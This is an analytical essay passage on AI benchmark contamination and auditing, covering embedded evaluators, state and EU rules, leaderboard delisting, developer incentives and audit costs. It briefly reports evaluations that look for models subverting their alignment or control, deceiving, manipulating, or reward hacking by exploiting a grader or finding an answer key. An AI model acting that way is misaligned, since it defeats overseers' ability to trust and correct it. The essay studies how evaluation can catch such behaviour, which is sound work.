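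Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or control. Apollo obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's job is closer to a benchmark audit. Its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which includes exploiting a grader, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will check whether the tests measure the right thing, but not whether a model has seen the questions.

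Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that scoped access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September. The difference could decide the result of a benchmark audit, because an assessor who can examine a model's behaviour but not its training data would have to rely on the same statistical detectors that outsiders use.

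*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those people. Gyges argues that such ties would disqualify an accountant. He also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms. The right to publish addresses part of his criticism, but not his point about revocation. Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal authority, and Anthropic set up this arrangement voluntarily. Still, METR could tell the public if Anthropic ended its access early, which would embarrass a company that had advertised the arrangement. Embarrassment is a weaker deterrent when an audit threatens only a few points on a coding benchmark.

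Embedded evaluators could investigate contamination in ways no outsider can, by searching the training data, asking engineers how they chose it, and looking up how many versions of a model the company had scored on the same test before release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around verifying or falsifying the developer's specific safety claims. A published benchmark score would suit that approach well because it is a precise claim. None of the agreements announced so far assigns anyone to check benchmark scores.

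### A peer-run alternative

*Benchmarking is Broken* proposes PeerBench, a testing system that no single company or owner would control. Wohnig and colleagues compare it to a supervised exam. Any team could enter a model by paying the computing costs, and every model would run under the same monitored conditions. Independent testers would write the questions and review one another's work. They would gain or lose reputation, which would determine how much their tests count. Proven data leakage would disqualify a submission.

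This addresses the problem at Chatbot Arena, where one organisation sets the rules and sells services to the entrants. Nobody would have to trust a single owner in the way FrontierMath's users had to trust Epoch. However, the testers might have their own conflicts of interest, since the people best able to write difficult AI tests often work for AI developers or hope to. A reputation system also favours whoever joined early, unless newcomers can gain influence quickly.

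Disqualification would be hard to use. Testers have no access to a commercial model's training data, so they could rarely prove a leak, and a leading developer could refuse to participate. PeerBench would be most useful if buyers or journalists came to expect a score from it. Until then, its power depends on whether developers want to take part.

### What the laws cover

The table lists the main legal instruments and how far each one reaches.

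| Instrument | Main requirements | Does it reach benchmark integrity? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers | Only where a score supports a statement about catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No, mainly safety processes |
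| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 | Probably only where a safety decision relied on the score |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the riskiest models assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes for risk evaluations, but not for scores used in marketing |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary commitments, including outside auditors | Not directly; the standards for internal controls are still to come |

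Of the three state laws, California's provides the clearest basis for enforcement. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could break the law if it tested whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, knew that the test was faulty, and cited the result as proof of safety. Reporting an inflated score on a maths test would almost certainly not break it.

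Unlike the other two state laws, Illinois's requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. Auditors checking whether a developer followed its safety framework may have to ask whether its tests were sound. But the audits don't begin until 2028, and a developer could pass one while advertising a contaminated programming score.

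The EU code comes closest to regulating how developers test. Its safety chapter requires risk evaluations to be scientifically rigorous, which includes being valid in their own setting, applicable outside it and reproducible. A contaminated test would not be valid even in its own setting. The chapter also calls for independent external evaluators in many cases. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The Act lets the European Commission conduct its own evaluations of general-purpose models, a power that CAISI and AISI lack.

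These rules mostly guard against scores that are too low, whereas overfitting makes leaderboard scores too high. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer benefits from a low score, because a high one may bring extra obligations or delay a release. An auditor therefore has to check that the developer tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. Developers have less incentive to let a model memorise the answers to such a test, because that would make it look more dangerous. A legal duty to test properly for dangerous abilities may therefore do little to make the scores in a product announcement more accurate.

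The White House accord has the nearest deadlines. Anthropic describes it as a pledge by companies to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters (December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could require a developer to record every run on a benchmark it reports, or to screen training data for test questions. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that ignored them would mainly risk its standing with the government.

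Ordinary law against deceptive advertising could apply to any benchmark score that a company uses to sell a product. A regulator or competitor would have to show that the score misled buyers, which would be difficult without the company's internal records because contamination tests are weak.

### Delisting, publication rules and purchasing

Benchmark owners can act without a new law. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC puzzles, has one of the most complete sets of rules. Its *ARC Prize Verified* requires every developer whose model the foundation tests to agree not to retain the questions. If the foundation concludes that someone targeted its hidden questions or otherwise manipulated a result, it can remove the score, announce the removal and ban the offender, permanently if necessary.

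The foundation takes donations from AI companies, but under stricter conditions than Epoch had when it took money from OpenAI. It names its donors and gives them no access to hidden questions and no say over when results appear. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about its results. A panel of three academics reviews the policy, but not individual scores.

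The foundation's publication rule closes a loophole that Arena left open. When the foundation tests an unreleased model, it publishes the result within 30 days of the model's public release, and no sponsor can delay it further. Developers therefore can't suppress a bad score for a model they release. They could still have several versions tested and release only the best, so the foundation also tells them that its tests are not a development tool.

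One of the foundation's checks on outside submissions is less reliable. It accepts a new score only if the results on the public and hidden questions are close, within 3 points for ARC-AGI-2. If each set had 100 tasks and a system's true score were 50% on both, the results would differ by more than 3 points over half the time by chance alone. The rule would then reject many valid entries, and it would still miss a method that had overfitted both sets equally.

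Delisting works only on developers that want to be listed. A benchmark owner also needs money to stay independent, and one that depends on the leading companies for fees or early access will hesitate to ban any of them. The ARC foundation's public rules help counter that hesitation, because the foundation would have to explain why it hadn't followed them.

Customers have more leverage. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing requirements, with the strictest rules for fields such as health and defence. They also suggest that governments require their suppliers to carry insurance for AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to ask for audits.

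A purchasing contract could go further than any current law on benchmark scores. It could require the developer to disclose how it searched its training data for test material, how many versions it scored, and whether the tested model is the one on sale. It could also require the developer to follow CAISI's advice on sharing agents' transcripts, and let the buyer end the contract if a disclosure proved false. A large buyer can test the model on its own unpublished tasks, taken from the work it wants the model to do, and use those results instead of the public score.

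## Why are these procedures not adopted more widely?

The main reason is that whoever adopts a stricter test has to spend more money or accept a lower score, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Cost and secrecy also matter, but they better explain why outsiders run few audits than why developers run few. In a 2025 review of about 100 studies critical of benchmarks, Eriksson and colleagues describe a mismatch in incentives, since academics want to publish methods, companies want sales, and regulators need to know how a system will behave in use.

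Even disclosures that take little effort are uncommon. The review cites a 2024 study in which only 9 of 30 models had a report on how much their training data overlapped with test data, and another in which only 4 of 24 benchmarks supplied scripts for reproducing their results. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) scored papers on how fully they described the benchmark, the test software, the model settings, the cost and the failures. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and four on older, fixed-question benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight disclosed what it cost to run the models. Ghaderi did the scoring alone, so the averages are rough.

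### A stricter score looks like a worse model

Suppose developers A and B have equally good models that would each score 80 on the usual test and 70 on a stricter version without the leaked questions. Buyers plan to spend $100 million and choose mostly by the published score. If both developers report the usual score, each gets $50 million. If only one reports the strict score, it gets $30 million and its rival gets $70 million. If both report the strict score, buyers trust the scores more and spend $120 million, so each developer gets $60 million. Both would earn more if they both switched to the strict score, but each earns more by reporting the usual score, whatever the other does.

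| Sales in $ millions | B reports the usual score | B reports the strict score |
|---|---|---|
| A reports the usual score | A 50, B 50 | A 70, B 30 |
| A reports the strict score | A 30, B 70 | A 60, B 60 |

A earns more by reporting the usual score whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both report it and earn 50 each, although they would earn 60 each if both switched. A promise to switch wouldn't hold without enforcement, because each could gain 10 by breaking it.

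This would change if buyers were suspicious of the usual score. Suppose a developer that alone keeps that score earns 55 instead of 70, and its stricter rival earns 45. Neither developer would then gain by breaking an agreement to adopt the stricter procedures. Neither would want to switch first, but a shared start date would be enough to get both to switch, without penalties.

The dollar amounts are invented, and the effect of a few benchmark points on real sales is hard to isolate. But developers' behaviour roughly fits the example. Ganhotra points out that they add footnotes about memorisation to their headline scores but keep reporting those scores. They do correct scores when the change is small, as when Anthropic lowered its BrowseComp result by a quarter of a point. OpenAI went further and dropped SWE-bench Verified, but a company that drops a benchmark doesn't have to publish a lower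 score on it. Benchmarks that reward abstention have the same problem, since a model that declines to guess loses accuracy.

The best remedy is for the benchmark's owner to change the rule for every entrant at once. One such change would be to give every model the same task training, which Hardt recommends in his article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The owner can do this with open models but needs the developer's cooperation for closed ones.

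### Buyers and journalists want one number

In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them (*More than Marketing?*, 2024). A research team lead said an academic paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People who worked on products and policy were more sceptical of benchmarks. One software developer had never seen anyone base a decision about launching a product on a benchmark, and several interviewees were building their own tests.

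Low scores ruled models out more often than high scores got them accepted. If buyers behave the same way, a developer that reports a strict score risks being dropped from the shortlist before anyone tries its model. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that companies had come to use outside benchmark scores routinely when choosing a model. This is compatible with the interviews if companies use public scores to draw up a shortlist and then choose from it using their own tests.

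Journalists add to the demand for simple rankings. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes that they help to perpetuate leaderboards by drawing on them when reporting on AI progress. A leaderboard could meet this demand more honestly by giving models the same rank when their scores differ by less than the margin of error. The table would stay simple, but companies would lose many of the records they like to announce.

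### Maintenance earns little credit

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that published questions would soon end up in training data, so he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date. The other four had made no updates since publication and planned none. One had meant to improve his benchmark but lost the incentive because he couldn't tell whether anyone was using it. With only five interviewees, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts, the study can't show how common this is, but the developers' reasons are plausible. Eriksson and colleagues also report that work on datasets has lower status than work on models.

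Retiring a benchmark is even less rewarding. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies have little reason to give up tests on which their models look good, and that a benchmark's creators may want to protect their reputations and earlier work. The paper cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions, or about 900, contain errors.

San Joaquin and colleagues propose that creators write a retirement plan at the start, and that public bodies such as the EU's AI Office publish lists of benchmarks that people should stop using. Each entry would give the reasons, suggest a replacement and explain how to interpret old scores, and creators could appeal. The lists would help with abandoned benchmarks, which have nobody left to retire them, but wouldn't fund upkeep. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) suggests publicly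 crediting the organisations that contribute benchmarks, but acknowledges that there is no agreement on who maintains them, how often to rerun them or who pays for the computing.

### What an audit costs

One test run is often affordable, but an audit may need dozens. The computing costs below come from *EarlyEval* (2026), *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The figures for PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce research papers, come from the EvalEval Coalition, as reported by ContextQA, a software-testing vendor.

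| Test | Computing cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, one pass by a frontier model | Several hundred dollars | *EarlyEval* |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, one pass by the costliest of three models | Over $2,200 | *EarlyEval* |
| GAIA, one run by a frontier model | Up to $2,829 | Hugging Face |
| Eight agent benchmarks, one agent | About $800 (median) | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
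| Nine agent benchmarks, nine models, 21,730 attempts | About $40,000 | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |
| PaperBench, one evaluation including the AI judge | About $9,500 | ContextQA |
| PaperBench, six models, three times each | Over $150,000 | ContextQA |

At $500 a pass, testing one model on SWE-bench Verified with the original wording and 20 rewordings would cost $10,500. Testing ten models would cost $105,000.

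Expert review can cost as much as computing. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers examined each of the 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. If each review took an hour and cost $100, the total would be $143,000, excluding repairs to the tasks. Writing new questions is also getting more expensive. In a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker from the data company Surge said that models have improved so much that only the best workers can now write useful material. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that benchmarks made of short, text-only, easily graded problems that human experts can solve are obsolete. Their replacements are likely to cost more because they involve longer tasks, harder grading or other media.

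These sums could stop a university group from running the checks, but a leading developer can afford to pay. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC puzzles.

Better methods can reduce the cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's shared software cut evaluations from weeks to hours. *EarlyEval* tries to predict from the start of an agent's attempt whether it will succeed, which could let an evaluator stop early. Researchers can also drop tasks that add little information. According to daily.dev's summary of the Hugging Face article, fixed-question benchmarks can shrink by a factor of 100 to 200 without changing the rankings, but agent benchmarks can shrink only by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

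Smaller tests are more useful for ranking models than for auditing them. An auditor usually wants to measure a gap between two scores, and small gaps take many questions to establish. Predicting an agent's result early in its attempt could also miss an agent that finds the answer key later.

Some audits take almost no work. SWE-bench (2025) describes a short script that one of its maintainers ran on every submission to two of its leaderboards. The script flags a submission only if the submission contains every changed block of the accepted fix, so it misses reworded copies. Any benchmark owner who keeps submissions could run a similar check.

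### New tests break the historical record

Scores on a corrected test aren't directly comparable with scores on the old one. San Joaquin and colleagues say that changing a benchmark can interrupt a leaderboard, invalidate a company's earlier claims and complicate its publicity. After OpenAI's two reversals on coding benchmarks, anyone tracking progress on either benchmark had to start again.

A new test would break continuity with earlier scores, but some of that continuity never existed, because the earlier scores are often less consistent than they look. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) describes a week in which Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. The published scores suggested that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best at agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6. Marie doubts that such scores are comparable, because companies say very little about the prompts, tools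 and sampling behind them.

The usual remedy is an overlap period. The benchmark's owner numbers each version, runs a group of models on both, and publishes the scores side by side. If ten models' scores all drop by 8 to 10 points on the new version, readers can roughly convert an old score to the new version. If the drops range from 2 to 20 points, no single conversion works, and the large drops deserve investigation. The owner has to run the older models before their developers withdraw them.

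### Each side hides what the other needs

Developers keep their training data secret because it is commercially valuable and may expose them to lawsuits. Evaluators keep test questions secret so that nobody can train on them. An evaluator therefore can't search the training data for the questions, and an honest developer can't remove leaked questions or check whether a low score comes from faulty ones.

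Hash matching, secure enclaves and embedded evaluators could each solve part of this problem, but none of them forces a reluctant developer to take part.

Secrecy is also a weak reason for not reporting overlap with a public test. Any developer can search its own training data for MMLU questions and publish the number of matches without revealing anything else. Since most developers in the 2024 study reported no overlap figures, the lack of a reward for reporting them is probably a bigger obstacle than the need for secrecy.

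### People disagree about what counts as cheating

The speaker from Surge described contamination as "the default outcome" unless a developer is very careful, though some companies deliberately train on test sets. If many people hear "contaminated" as an accusation of fraud, a developer that discloses an accidental leak may suffer more than one that never checked for leaks. Training on questions similar to those in the test is even harder to classify, because some people see it as teaching to the test and others as ordinary preparation.

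Benchmark owners could avoid much of this argument by asking developers to state which practice sets they trained on, how they searched their training data for test questions and what they removed. Readers could then decide whether the preparation was fair, and owners would need to define cheating only if they wanted to impose penalties.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes one norm for coding benchmarks: "no leaderboard without an audit trail." The essay, which *Communications of the ACM* has accepted for publication, lists what should accompany a score:

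- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- any requirements that the tests enforce but the tasks don't state
- what the organisers did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

Companies would have to do the same for their internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE (Internal), up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without saying what was in the test or how anyone had checked it.

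The norm deals best with the loss of comparability, because the old score stays beside the cleaner one. It also takes little extra work where a review has already been done. OpenAI, for example, would only have to publish the task labels from its two coding audits. But the norm provides no funding for new reviews.

A disclosure norm would reduce the competitive penalty only if a leaderboard applied it to everyone. Even then, a developer that dislikes the rule could publish its score in its own announcement, and journalists could quote the higher of the two numbers. The norm is weakest on secrecy, since readers would have to take the developer's word for any search of its training data. A developer can also document a bad test in detail, and Ghaderi warns that disclosure doesn't make a result trustworthy. Still, the norm requires so little that a leaderboard could adopt most of it without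 waiting for new research.

### The case against more auditing

Hardt gives critics of auditing their best argument. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because they drove progress even though researchers ignored the statistical rules. Models kept their ranking when researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set. The main ImageNet-era models also kept their ranking when researchers trained them from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset built to be as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. If benchmarks exist to show which method is better, an inflated score may do little harm.

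Hardt doesn't extend this reassurance to language models. Their developers train them on different, unknown data, so some models have had more practice than others. Many language-model leaderboards also combine several tasks, which can make rankings unstable. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two, and B beats A on the third, so A leads. Then two weak models join. They lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, while B's are 2, 2 and 1, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

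Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview with Hardt, summarises his view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable." That seems a fair reading of his evidence, which supports relaxed rules when comparing methods trained on the same data but not when comparing commercial language models.

Another objection is that the people making important decisions don't rely on public scores. The industry developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed used internal tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, user logs and feedback. These can change as fast as the product. If a company already knows how good its model is, an inflated public score misleads only outsiders, but these include regulators and small buyers, who can't see the internal tests. Companies can also overfit their internal tests by reusing them, and nobody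 outside would notice.

Expensive audit requirements could also favour large firms. A requirement to repeat PaperBench three times would be a minor expense for a leading developer but could exclude a university group. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that industry's share of the largest AI models had already risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The risk of excluding smaller groups is a good argument against making every entrant pay for a full audit, but a much weaker one against requiring a short disclosure or against audits that the leaderboard's owner or a public funder pays for. Rules could also require expensive checks only for models that claim a record score.

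### What needs research and what needs rules

Technical work could do most to reduce costs. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses using AI to speed up benchmark development, and AI reviewers already help find broken tasks and suspicious transcripts. Better statistical methods could link scores from old and new versions of a test, and secure matching could let evaluators search training data without seeing it. These tools would make audits cheaper and safer for companies that want them.

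Even a free, perfect audit wouldn't change the incentives in the two-developer example. If it lowered a model's score from 80 to 70, the developer would still lose sales by being the only one to publish the result. Only a rule that also covers competitors can remove that disadvantage. Retirement dates, version numbers and the definition of a disqualifying leak also need shared rules, because they are useful mainly when everyone follows them.

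A popular leaderboard could impose such a rule without a new law by refusing to list any score that lacks an audit trail. In the example, a developer that kept the usual score while its rival switched earned 70. If losing its place on the leaderboard cut that below the 60 it would earn by switching, the developer would do better to switch too. The rule would fail if buyers cared so little about the leaderboard that the developer still earned more than 60 without switching, or if the leaderboard's owner depended too heavily on the largest developers to refuse their scores.
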